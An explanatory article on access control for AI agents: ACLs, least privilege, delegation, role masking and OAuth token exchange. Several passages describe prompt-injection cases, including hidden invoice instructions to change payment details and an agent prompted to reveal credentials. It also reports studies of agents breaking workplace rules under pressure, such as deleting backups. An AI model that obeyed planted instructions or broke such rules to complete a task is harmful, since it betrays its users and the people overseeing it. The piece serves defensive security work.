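# Access control lists and stored grants for AI agents

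## What permission lists and stored grants are

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a protected resource in a computer system, such as a file or a database table. Each entry says who may use the resource and what they may do with it. For example, Alice may read and write a file, while Bob may only read it. Operating systems have used these lists since the 1960s. Administrators now write them for AI agents too, and the agents' users add entries, often by clicking a button such as "always allow". The software stores that permission and applies it to similar requests later. These permissions can outlast the work they were given for, so it matters how broad they are, whether that changes, and how they can be revoked.

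### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and act on other systems. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern as a model calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool. For instance, an agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary searches the mailbox, opens some messages and writes a file.

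Each of those steps is a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. The model only produces text. Other software reads the function's name and arguments from that text and passes the call to the system that runs the function. A permission check belongs between the request and its execution.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by other software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers can expose data through an MCP server or build an application (the client) that connects to one. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what the server offers and a `tools/call` request to use it. In one of the specification's examples, the client calls a tool named `get_weather` with the argument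 "New York" and gets back a temperature. The standard has spread quickly, and in July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

MCP defines how an agent makes a request, but each server decides what a given caller may do. Servers must have proper access controls, and they may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The specification recommends but does not require having a person who can deny a call, so an application can follow the standard without ever asking anyone.

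### The access matrix

A company's finance department might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice and compares the bank details with the supplier register. It checks the ledger and the payment queue to see whether the company has already paid or is about to. If it finds no problems, it creates a draft payment for a person to release. If something does not match, it writes to the supplier.

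The agent is a principal, meaning an identity that can hold permissions, as people, services and groups can also be. The things to protect are five resources: the invoice folder, the supplier register, the payment queue, the ledger and outgoing mail. A principal might perform four operations on each resource: read, create, change and delete. A permission pairs one operation with one resource, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible permissions. The invoice agent needs six of them: to read the invoices, the supplier register, the payment queue and the ledger, and to create payment drafts and mail. An administrator who sets all 20 separately has 2<sup>20</sup> possible settings, a little over a million, and only one grants exactly those six permissions.

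The standard way to write this down comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It is a table called the access matrix, with a row for every principal (the "subject") and a column for every resource (the "object"). In today's usual notation, M[s, o] is the set of operations that subject s may perform on object o. Lampson's own letter was A, and his word for subjects was "domains". Here is the matrix for the invoice agent, with a finance clerk added for comparison:

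| | Invoice folder | Supplier register | Payment queue | Ledger | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice agent** | read | read | read, create | read | create |
| **Finance clerk** | read, create, delete | read, create, change | read, create, change | read, create | read, create |

When subject s asks to perform operation p on object o, the system allows it if p is in M[s, o] and refuses it otherwise. For example, M[invoice agent, payment queue] is {read, create}, so the agent can add a draft to the queue. Releasing a draft counts as a change, so the agent can't do it, but the clerk can.

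In a real organisation the matrix has thousands of rows and columns, and most cells are empty. Lampson considered storing it as one long table of subject, object and operations, but judged this usually impractical. Systems therefore store it by column or by row. A column, kept with the resource, is an access control list. For example, the payment queue's list holds the entries "invoice agent: read, create" and "finance clerk: read, create, change". A row, kept with the principal, is a list of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named on it.

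The two forms hold the same information at any one moment, but systems check them differently. With an ACL, the system guarding the payment queue identifies the caller and looks them up in the list. With capabilities, it examines the ticket, and the caller's name does not matter. An ACL makes it easy to see who can touch the payment queue, but finding everything the invoice agent can touch means going through every resource. Capabilities reverse this. The MCP specification draws the same distinction between ACLs and capabilities for handles, which are identifiers a server gives out so that later calls can refer to something such as a shopping basket. If the server knows who its callers are, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. Otherwise, the handle is a ticket that works for anyone who holds it.

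An ACL is reliable only if the system correctly identifies who sent each request. In Lampson's model, the system attaches the sender's number to each message, and the sender cannot change it. If the finance department lets the agent log in with the clerk's account, the payment queue receives the agent's requests as coming from "finance clerk" and applies the permissions listed for the clerk.

Administrators usually define a role, which is a named set of permissions, and assign it to any number of principals rather than fill in cells one principal at a time. A role called "invoice processing" could hold the six permissions above, so a second invoice agent would need only that one assignment.

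### Three rules for a sound check

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute laws. Three apply directly to how a system should decide on a request.

An access control system should refuse by default, so that access exists only where someone has granted it. If an administrator forgets an entry in a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody complains the same day. A missing entry in a list of prohibitions lets a bad request through, possibly without anyone noticing. For example, if the supplier register gains a function for merging two suppliers, the invoice agent can use it from the first day under a list of prohibitions, but under default refusal it must wait until a person allows it.

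The system should also check every access. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. Anyone who stores such results has to update them whenever the authority changes. The same caution applies to "always allow", because it is a remembered answer.

The remaining rule, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error. It also helps investigators if someone tampers with the supplier register, because they can rule out every program that had no permission to change it. For the invoice agent, the six permissions are the least set, and any of the other 14 would be excess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a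 stricter version for agents, in which developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity, and the scope changes with the task. By that standard, six permissions are sometimes too many, because the agent doesn't need the two "create" permissions while it is only checking whether an invoice is a duplicate.

### Permissions, grants and approvals

A permission, such as "create, payment queue", describes something that a principal might be allowed to do, without assigning it to anyone. A grant is the record that gives a permission to a principal or a role, along with any conditions and an end date. For example, a grant might allow the invoice agent to create payment drafts of up to £5,000 until 31 March.

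An approval is a person's consent to one requested action. For example, an agent asks to send an email to a supplier, a clerk reads it and clicks "allow", and the email goes out. Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish approvals from grants in much the same way in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their account, a grant delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, so as to leave room for human judgment.

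If the clerk clicks "always allow" instead, the software stores a saved approval, a rule that lets later matching actions run without asking again. Products differ in what they store and in what counts as a match, and these differences determine which actions the rule allows. Although the clerk created the rule after reading one email, it will also cover emails that no one has read.

A standing grant is one that stays in force after the task it was made for. A saved approval usually becomes a standing grant when the first task ends, and so does an administrator's entry with no end date, even if it was carefully written.

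Zhou and Zhang also warn against treating a tool's presence as permission to use it. The invoice agent's mail software may well include a function that deletes messages, and `tools/list` may show it, but the listing only shows what the agent can ask for.

### Why agents strain the scheme

Access control developed around people and fixed programs. A developer who writes an ordinary phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can analyse the code to check that list. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent has no such program to analyse. It starts from a sentence the user gives it and works out the steps as it goes. Their example is a request to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of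 the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions, and nobody could have written either set before the user made the request.

Different routes to the same goal also need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can produce a report by processing records locally or by sending them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. Whoever writes the grant has to guess which route the agent will take. A grant that is too narrow stops the agent partway through the task, and one that is too broad gives it permissions it seldom needs. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often pick an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do, so they can't be relied on to make up for a broad grant.

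Text that an agent reads can also change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and nothing in the technology inherently separates them. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports a case similar to the invoice agent's work, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. Attackers also plant instructions on public web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google counted 32% more malicious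 injections on such pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, and the security company Forcepoint found one that specified a complete PayPal transaction, though neither saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The NCSC's researchers wrote that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Developers cannot simply train models to ignore instructions in what they read, because an agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's description.

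A model may or may not follow an instruction in its prompt, whereas other software enforces a permission regardless of what the model concludes. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break such instructions. It tested 12 open models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure required two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool showed that one was missing. Across the scenarios, the models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. These figures rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the work through to completion and sent them back whenever they stopped early.

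Almost none of these violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under that pressure, the rule's text had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b when the rule was in a document and the pressure was on. Every scenario forced a conflict, so these are not rates for ordinary office work. Still, a violation counted only if the protected item had changed, so the systems behind the tools must have let the agent change it.

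*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents whose memory still held withdrawn policies, reports a similar result for prohibitions. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the prompt contained no opposing rule, and in 12.9% when it explicitly prohibited the action. One scenario, deleting backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 violations of the prohibition, and without it the rate was 4.6%. Even that lower rate probably overstates the prohibition's effect, since models tend to refuse some of the actions anyway.

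A model is also not a good choice for applying the list itself. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models a role's permissions and a question about a database, and asked them to answer or refuse accordingly. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 for its refusals, where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when a separate step checked the query against the policy. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may well do better. But the researchers produced their answer key with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each query with those the role allowed, and such a program gives the same result every time. Christodorescu and colleagues note more generally that if a safeguard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

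The payment queue and the other four systems, or software in front of them, should therefore check the invoice agent's permissions. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to delete a payment, the queue rejects the call. But the agent can still do harm with its six permissions. A planted instruction can lead it to draft a payment to the wrong account, or to read the ledger and mail its contents to a stranger, and each of those calls matches an entry on the list.

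## Whose permissions an agent acts with

The invoice agent takes requests from people whose permissions differ from its own. One clerk can release payments, which the agent can't do, and another isn't allowed to open the ledger, which the agent reads every day. If the second clerk asks the agent what the company paid a supplier last year, whether the agent can look it up depends on whose permissions the ledger checks.

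### Who may call the agent and what it may touch

An agent is a resource as well as a principal, because an administrator decides who may use it. It therefore has its own access control list, which controls who may start the agent but does not affect what the agent may read or change once it is running.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support, and its customers can build agents on it. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, it is a common mistake to assume that an agent's access control list defines what the agent does. The AI-generated summary at the top of ServiceNow's own *Permissions-based access control* makes this mistake. It describes the lists as covering "which data the agent can access once invoked", while the main text assigns that to a different setting.

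A ServiceNow administrator can open an agent to everyone including guests, to anyone who has signed in, or to people with at least one of several specified roles. The caller must also satisfy the access control list of every tool and other agent attached to that agent, even those the task won't need. A clerk who isn't allowed to use a rarely needed refund tool therefore can't run an agent that includes it. New ServiceNow installations deny access to an agent that has no list. Older installations that upgrade continue to allow access until an administrator changes the default.

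In ServiceNow, the "run as" setting controls what the agent can access. By default, the agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of whoever called it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a dedicated account whose roles stay the same for every caller. ServiceNow offers this option for work that needs more access than the caller has, so the agent can complete requests that the caller's own roles would not allow.

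### Borrowed credentials, a separate account, or both identities

ServiceNow's two options correspond to the two older ways of connecting a program to a protected system, which are to let it use a person's credentials or to give it its own account. A newer arrangement sends both the person's identity and the program's with each request.

The invoice agent can do everything the clerk can if it uses the clerk's credentials, including releasing payments. The queue's log shows only the clerk, so an investigator can't tell from it whether the clerk or the agent released a fraudulent payment. Arcjet, a security company, calls this impersonation in *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*. It accepts that some old systems allow nothing else, and advises keeping such access narrow and brief and having the service that issues the credentials record it.

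An agent with its own account has the same permissions no matter who is asking, and the log shows the agent but not the person behind the request. *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, an Amazon Web Services article republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes this as collapsing the audit trail, since every system the agent calls has to trust it unconditionally. The log is even less informative if several agents share one account.

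Giving an agent a separate account limits its access only if someone restricts that account's permissions. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a single prompt could make an agent on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, reveal its temporary credentials. The default role behind them was so broad that an attacker could reach other agents in the same AWS account and region, along with their source code and their users' conversations. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, Zenity reported this in December 2025. Amazon had closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. Google's documented defaults are narrower. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* lists access to a model and to the agent's own logs, sessions, memories and similar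 resources.

An account can also get permissions that nobody meant to give it. Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can give an agent a user account like an employee's, and companies often use rules to add accounts to Entra groups automatically. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a rule for "all member users" matched an agent's account. The agent inherits whatever access the group has, possibly without the group's owner noticing. Administrators can keep agents out by adding a condition to the rule.

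A request can carry both identities, which is usually called delegation, or acting "on behalf of" a user. The payment queue then receives something like "invoice agent, acting for finance clerk", and it can check and log both names. Google Cloud records both identities for agents that use its identity service on a user's behalf.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the resource's log shows |
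|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | Everything the user may do | The user |
| Separate account | Everything the account may do, whoever asks | The agent |
| Both identities | Only what both may do, if the resource checks both | The user and the agent |

The condition in the last row matters because a system can receive two names and check only one. In Entra, an access rule that targets an agent's identity doesn't cover requests the agent makes on a user's behalf, for which Entra evaluates the user instead.

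### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called this the confused deputy. The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file.

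A shared agent with its own account is in the same position. Suppose a clerk who may not read the ledger asks the invoice agent what the company paid a certain supplier last year. The ledger's list includes "invoice agent: read", so the agent can retrieve the figures and pass them on. The clerk has then read part of the ledger, even though every check worked as configured. ServiceNow deliberately creates these conditions with its AI user. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent running under such an account succeeds even when a user with lower privileges calls it. The list of who may call the agent is then the main control keeping low-privilege employees from everything the account can reach, so the administrator has to write it as if it were the ledger's own list.

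Prompt injection widens the group of people who can misuse the agent. A supplier who is on none of the company's access control lists can still send it an invoice containing instructions. If the agent follows them, it acts with its own permissions.

When an agent borrows a user's credentials, the risk of misuse shifts to the tools it calls. If the agent passes the clerk's login token to a mail tool, that tool can also use the token to access the payment queue. The AWS article warns that forwarding tokens unchanged turns every tool into a confused deputy.

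Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the tickets described in the previous section. A user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file, and no user would have had one for the billing file. Most companies use access control lists, where the usual remedy is for the resource to check the person as well as the agent. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which Sales and Finance staff share one agent. The agent passes on information about the employee, and the systems holding the customer data return only what that employee may see. Amazon's engineers conclude that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". That is true of the database in their example, which checks credentials tied to the user's department. For document collections, however, the example relies on a filter in the application, and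 Amazon recommends separate collections for stricter isolation. A planted instruction can also still make the agent misuse any permission the current user has.

### Adding roles and intersecting permissions

Role-based access control is the name for assigning permissions through roles. The identity software maker WSO2 describes, in WSO2's *Access control for agents*, a customer support role for agents that covers the customer database, the knowledge base and the ticket system. If a principal has several roles, its permissions are the union of theirs. Writing P for a set of permissions:

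P(principal) = P(role 1) ∪ P(role 2) ∪ … ∪ P(role n)

Suppose an administrator gives the invoice agent a second role, "supplier maintenance", with permission to read, create and change entries in the supplier register. The agent could already read the register, so the new role adds two permissions and raises its total from six to eight. In this model, an extra role can add permissions but never remove any.

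A union is the wrong way to combine a user's permissions with an agent's. It would give the clerk the agent's access to the ledger, and give the agent the clerk's power to release payments. The safer rule for delegated work is an intersection:

effective permissions = P(user) ∩ P(agent's role) ∩ organisation's limit

The last term is what the company allows any agent to do. A request goes through only if the user's permissions, the agent's role and the company's limit all allow it. Suppose the agent's role includes six permissions, and a clerk has all of them except reading the ledger but can also release payments. When acting for the clerk, the agent can't read the ledger because the clerk lacks that permission, and it can't release payments because its role doesn't include that. It can use the other five permissions if the company's limit allows them.

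With those five permissions, the agent can still draft payments, but it can no longer check the ledger to see whether the company has already paid. An intersection may remove a permission that made another one safe to use, so the agent's software should stop when a required permission is missing. ServiceNow prevents agents from running with only some of the permissions they need by requiring the caller to satisfy the access control list of every attached tool, although this requirement looks clumsy.

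The rule is now the common position among large vendors. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most the employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026). Microsoft announced a feature called Dynamic Permissions in October. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes it as giving an agent only the permissions an approved task needs. Company-wide policy sets the outer limit and stops the agent from gaining authority that its user lacks. The task, the company policy and the user's authority correspond to the three terms of the formula, with the task replacing the role.

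An agent's permissions can also depend on both its role and its current task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tool its current step requires, so that it can't send email while adding up a total. The paper treats roles as a more durable limit on the kinds of action the agent may ever take.

ServiceNow applies the intersection to roles and calls this role masking. The administrator lists the approved roles, and an agent running as a dynamic user gets only the listed roles that the caller also holds. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, a mask never adds a role.

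Comparing roles can give a stricter result than comparing permissions. Suppose a clerk can read the ledger through a role called "bookkeeping", and the agent's mask includes a role called "auditing", which also allows reading the ledger. The clerk and the mask share that permission but don't share a role, so the agent can't read the ledger if roles are compared. Comparing roles never gives the agent a permission that comparing permissions would deny, because every permission in a shared role belongs to both sides.

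Some agents run with no user present, such as on a nightly schedule. Only the agent's role and the organisation's limit then restrict what it can do. In ServiceNow, a system session replaces the caller, and role masks still apply. If the agent's role is slightly too broad, an intern's narrower permissions limit the harm when the intern is the caller, but a nightly run has no user whose permissions could do the same.

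### When access differs for each resource

Roles save work when many principals need the same access, but they save much less when access depends on the particular resource. Suppose a company has 40 subsidiaries, each with its own invoice folder and payment queue. Some agents may only read a subsidiary's invoices, and others may also draft its payments. The company needs 40 × 2 = 80 roles. If access within each subsidiary also differs for each of 3,000 suppliers, it needs 80 × 3,000 = 240,000 roles, each of which is a single cell of the access matrix with a name attached.

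Relationship-based access control stores facts about how things are connected and works out permissions from them. The best-known example is Zanzibar, Google's internal authorization system, which Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described in 2019. It handles trillions of access control entries for services such as Drive and YouTube. Each entry is a short record, called a tuple, that links a user or group to an object through a named relation. OpenFGA is an open-source system built on the same design, and OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* explains how to use it for agents. For the invoice agent, an administrator might store two facts:

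- the agent is a viewer of the folder "North"
- the folder "North" is the parent of invoice 881

A single general rule then lets anyone who can view a folder view what is inside it. When the agent asks for invoice 881, the system follows the link from the invoice to its folder, finds the agent among the folder's viewers and allows the request. The company has to record which folder each invoice is in, but it already does that. It doesn't have to define a role for each folder or change the rule when it adds a 41st subsidiary.

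OpenFGA treats an agent as a principal, like any user. It also stores delegation as a relation, such as "this agent can act on behalf of this clerk", which an administrator can delete without changing the clerk's own access. OpenFGA can look up both who can view an invoice and which invoices an agent can view, which plain access control lists don't do easily.

The drawback is that an agent's access can change without anyone editing a permission. If an employee moves a salary file into the "North" folder, the agent can read it from that moment, because the rule about folders applies to everything in them. Entra's rule-based groups carry the same risk. An administrator who wants to know what an agent can reach therefore has to check again from time to time.

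### Passing permissions to sub-agents

An agent may split its work among other agents. The invoice agent could start a sub-agent whose only job is to read an invoice and return the amount and the bank details. The rule for this is that a child's permissions must be a subset of its parent's:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

If every step obeys the rule, no agent in the chain can exceed the permissions at the start of it, however long the chain is. Delegation can also be safer than using a single agent. The sub-agent reads text written by outsiders, but the only permission it needs is to read the invoice folder. If the text contains an instruction to draft a payment or send an email, the sub-agent has no permission to do either. It could still return false bank details to its parent, so the parent compares them with the supplier register.

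ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives an unusually precise account of how a product handles such a chain, in this case a workflow that calls agents, which call tools. It gives the order in which the platform applies each access control list and role mask. The table uses the example of a hypothetical clerk with three roles: invoice processing, ledger reading and supplier maintenance.

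| Check | Setting | Roles left |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow's list | Caller needs invoice processing | All three |
| Workflow's mask | Approves invoice processing and ledger reading | Invoice processing, ledger reading |
| Agent's list | Caller needs ledger reading | Invoice processing, ledger reading |
| Agent's mask | Approves ledger reading and payroll reading | Ledger reading |
| Tool's list | Caller needs supplier maintenance | Refused |

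The tool rejects the request because the workflow's mask had already removed the required role, even though the clerk has it. The agent's mask allows payroll reading, but the agent can't read payroll because the clerk never had that permission. If the request had passed, some tools could have applied their own masks.

An AI user breaks this chain. Suppose the workflow runs under a dedicated account that has the payroll role. ServiceNow then compares the agent's mask with that account's roles instead of the clerk's, so the agent can read payroll data no matter who called the workflow. Its permissions are still a subset of its parent's, but no longer a subset of the person's. If the agent itself runs as an AI user, it receives all of that account's roles and may have more permissions than its parent as well. The subset rule protects the company only if the chain starts with the person and no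 step switches to an account with more permissions.

OAuth is the usual way to pass limited authority between different companies' systems. It is a standard that lets one application get access to another on a user's behalf without learning the user's password. The application uses a token, which is a signed record of what its holder may do. RFC 8693, an extension from 2020, defines token exchange, in which a program presents one token to an authorization server and asks for another that suits its next call. The new token names the user as the subject and can name the agent as the actor. If the invoice agent calls a sub-agent, the next token can list the sub-agent as the current actor, with the invoice agent nested behind it. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information, and a resource should base its decision only on the user and the current actor.

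Token exchange records the chain, but it doesn't force each token to be narrower than the last. The server that issues the tokens has to apply the subset rule. Uber published a design of this kind in May 2026. In that design, according to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, an agent for on-call engineers calls an investigation agent, which calls a gateway to the company's MCP tools. Each hop is a token exchange that narrows the scope and records who is acting for whom.

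### What the large cloud providers offer

By late 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had ways to give an agent its own identity and to let it act for a user. These methods differed in their details and in how complete they were.

Microsoft says its Entra Agent ID is generally available. Administrators can assign bundles of access to agents that act for users and to agents that act alone. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person responsible for it, and the software can transfer that role when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves. Entra's audit log has a field that marks whether an account belongs to an agent, because the log otherwise records an agent's user account as an ordinary user. Entra creates agent identities from a template, and Compass Security (2026) points out that the template holds the login credentials for all of them, so anyone who steals those credentials may gain control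 of every agent made from it. Microsoft's planned Dynamic Permissions would go further than Agent ID. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes a plan in which an agent starts with no lasting permissions and receives access for each task.

Google ties an agent's identity to the place where the agent runs. Agents don't share identities by default, and no other account can impersonate them. Each agent proves who it is with a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Its access tokens for Google's cloud work only with that certificate, so a stolen token is of little use without it. An administrator can also set a "principal access boundary", which limits the resources an agent can reach, whatever grants it has. This boundary is the organisation's limit in the intersection rule. Deleting the agent doesn't delete its grants, which is a revocation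 problem.

Amazon made token exchange for agents generally available on 30 April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes how an agent can exchange the user's token for a narrower one that carries the identities of both the user and the agent and works only at the intended resource. This removes the risk of a mail tool having a token that also gives access to the payment queue. Around its conference at the start of December, Amazon added a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. A preview feature also lets customers distinguish between agents that share a role, in both access rules and logs, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*.

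Several of these products also reduce how often users must give approval. Amazon's token exchange removes the separate consent screen for each resource. Its new Credential Broker, in preview since 29 November, connects agents to outside services such as Salesforce and restricts an agent acting for a user to that user's access. The user approves once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に*. This spares users repeated prompts during a long task, but if the renewals continue after the task ends, the approval becomes a standing grant.

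None of the three covers a whole company. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large businesses will run agents across several clouds and applications and need to govern them as one environment. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. An invoice agent might run on Amazon's cloud, send mail through Microsoft and read a ledger that a third company hosts. Each provider can enforce the intersection rule on its own resources, but the finance department has to compile its own full list of what the agent can do.

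## How a permission names a resource

How much an entry on an access control list allows depends on what it names. An entry for "calendar" can cover a whole account, one function of the calendar software, or the events of a single month.

### Why the name of a tool is too coarse

An agent asked what is on a user's calendar for 15 October 2026 needs to read only that day's events. Sharma and Grossman (2026) observe in *AC4A* that current agent systems usually offer all-or-nothing access, so the user has to give the agent access to the entire calendar. An agent with that much access might delete an event when asked to find room for a meeting.

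OAuth restricts an application through scopes, which are named permissions that the service's owner defines in advance and the user accepts on a consent screen. Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* includes one scope for viewing events on all the user's calendars, one for viewing and editing them, and one that also covers sharing and permanently deleting calendars. None of these scopes specifies a particular date or event. Similarly, Google describes the `gmail.send` scope as "Send email on your behalf", with no limit on the recipient or the content.

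A scope can't give an application more access than the user has. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that scopes limit what an application may do for a user, while the server that holds the resource still makes the authorization decision. But that server usually lets users delete their own events, so its check doesn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong one.

Ordinary software often holds a broader scope than it uses. Cronofy, a service that connects applications to calendars, needs Google's full-access scope to create calendars, and that scope also allows deleting them. The company reassures customers that it has no code that can delete a calendar. An agent's developer can't offer the same reassurance if the agent has a general calendar tool, because the model chooses which calls to make while the agent runs.

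Tools for agents can also have more access than they need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, gives the examples of a file tool that needs only one project folder but can write anywhere in a user's home directory, and a Salesforce tool that needs only sales opportunities but can retrieve any record.

Choosing the narrowest scope can be difficult because each available grant may allow operations that the others don't. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used tables published by Google and Microsoft to count the operations that each permission allows. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an application can use a grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265, and neither set contains the other. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, it can use a grant that allows 286 operations, 144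 of which change something, or one that allows 565, 61 of which do. Which grant is safer depends on whether the company worries more about disclosure or damage.

About 30% of the tasks that Xu generated from Microsoft's table had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of the tasks based on Google's resources. Xu built these tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates may differ for agents' real work. The permissions' names are also a poor guide to their breadth. Six frontier models picked the grant with the fewest operations in 54.6% of decisions when given only the names, and in 79.9% when also given the number of operations each grant allowed.

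### Four levels of detail

A permission for the calendar request could name any of four things:

| What the permission names | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | The calendar account | Read, create, change and delete any event |
| Tool | `get_events` | Read events on any date |
| Tool with argument limits | `get_events`, with dates in October 2026 | Read October's events through this tool |
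| Resource | Events in October 2026, read | Read October's events through any tool or page |

A permission that names a tool can let an agent read a calendar but not delete from it, if the calendar has a separate tool for each, but it can't limit which events the agent reads. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. From the permission, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers, not the amount or the recipient. The researchers also simulated calls that used the same tool but changed the amount or the recipient, and a tool-level permission allowed all of them, as it must by definition.

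Limits on a tool's arguments deal with some of this. An email tool might accept only certain recipients, for instance, and coding agents often match text patterns against shell commands. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, introduced an OAuth extension for detailed requests because scopes suit only coarse ones, such as reading a user's profile. The application sends a structured record instead of a scope. For a payment, the record can give the amount (€123.50) and the payee's name and bank account. For files, it can specify read access to one directory and write access to a single file in it.

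These records must be written carefully because each one requests every combination of the values in its fields. If one record lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it requests all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two records. The standard has no general method for deciding whether one request covers more access than another, because each service defines what the fields mean.

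Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that no permission fixed in advance can be detailed enough. If a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the amount is unknown until the agent reads the balance. A scope such as "transfer up to $500" would still allow a $499 payment when the user asked for $100, and covering every combination of amount and recipient would take an enormous number of scopes. Asking the user to confirm each call avoids this, but Sharma, Jiang and colleagues expect people to tire of checking low-level calls and switch on automatic approval. Their argument is strongest for payments and weaker for calendars, where a user can name a natural unit, such as a month, before the agent starts.

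A limit on a tool's arguments applies only to that tool. A calendar might have separate tools for listing, searching and exporting events, and each may express dates differently. If an administrator limits the listing tool to October but forgets the export tool, the agent can still export the whole year. A permission that names the October events themselves applies to all three tools. Someone still has to work out which events each tool reaches, but the application's developer can do that once, so the people who write permissions don't have to.

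### How AC4A describes resources

AC4A, short for "access control for agents", is a research prototype that works at the resource level. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, in which a parent includes everything below it. The calendar's tree runs from year to month to day. A path through the tree, with values filled in, identifies a set of events:

- `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` covers the events on 15 October 2026.
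- `Year(2026)::Month(October)` covers the whole month.
- `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers January in every year, because the question mark is a wildcard that stands for any value.
- `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` covers the 15th of every month in 2026.

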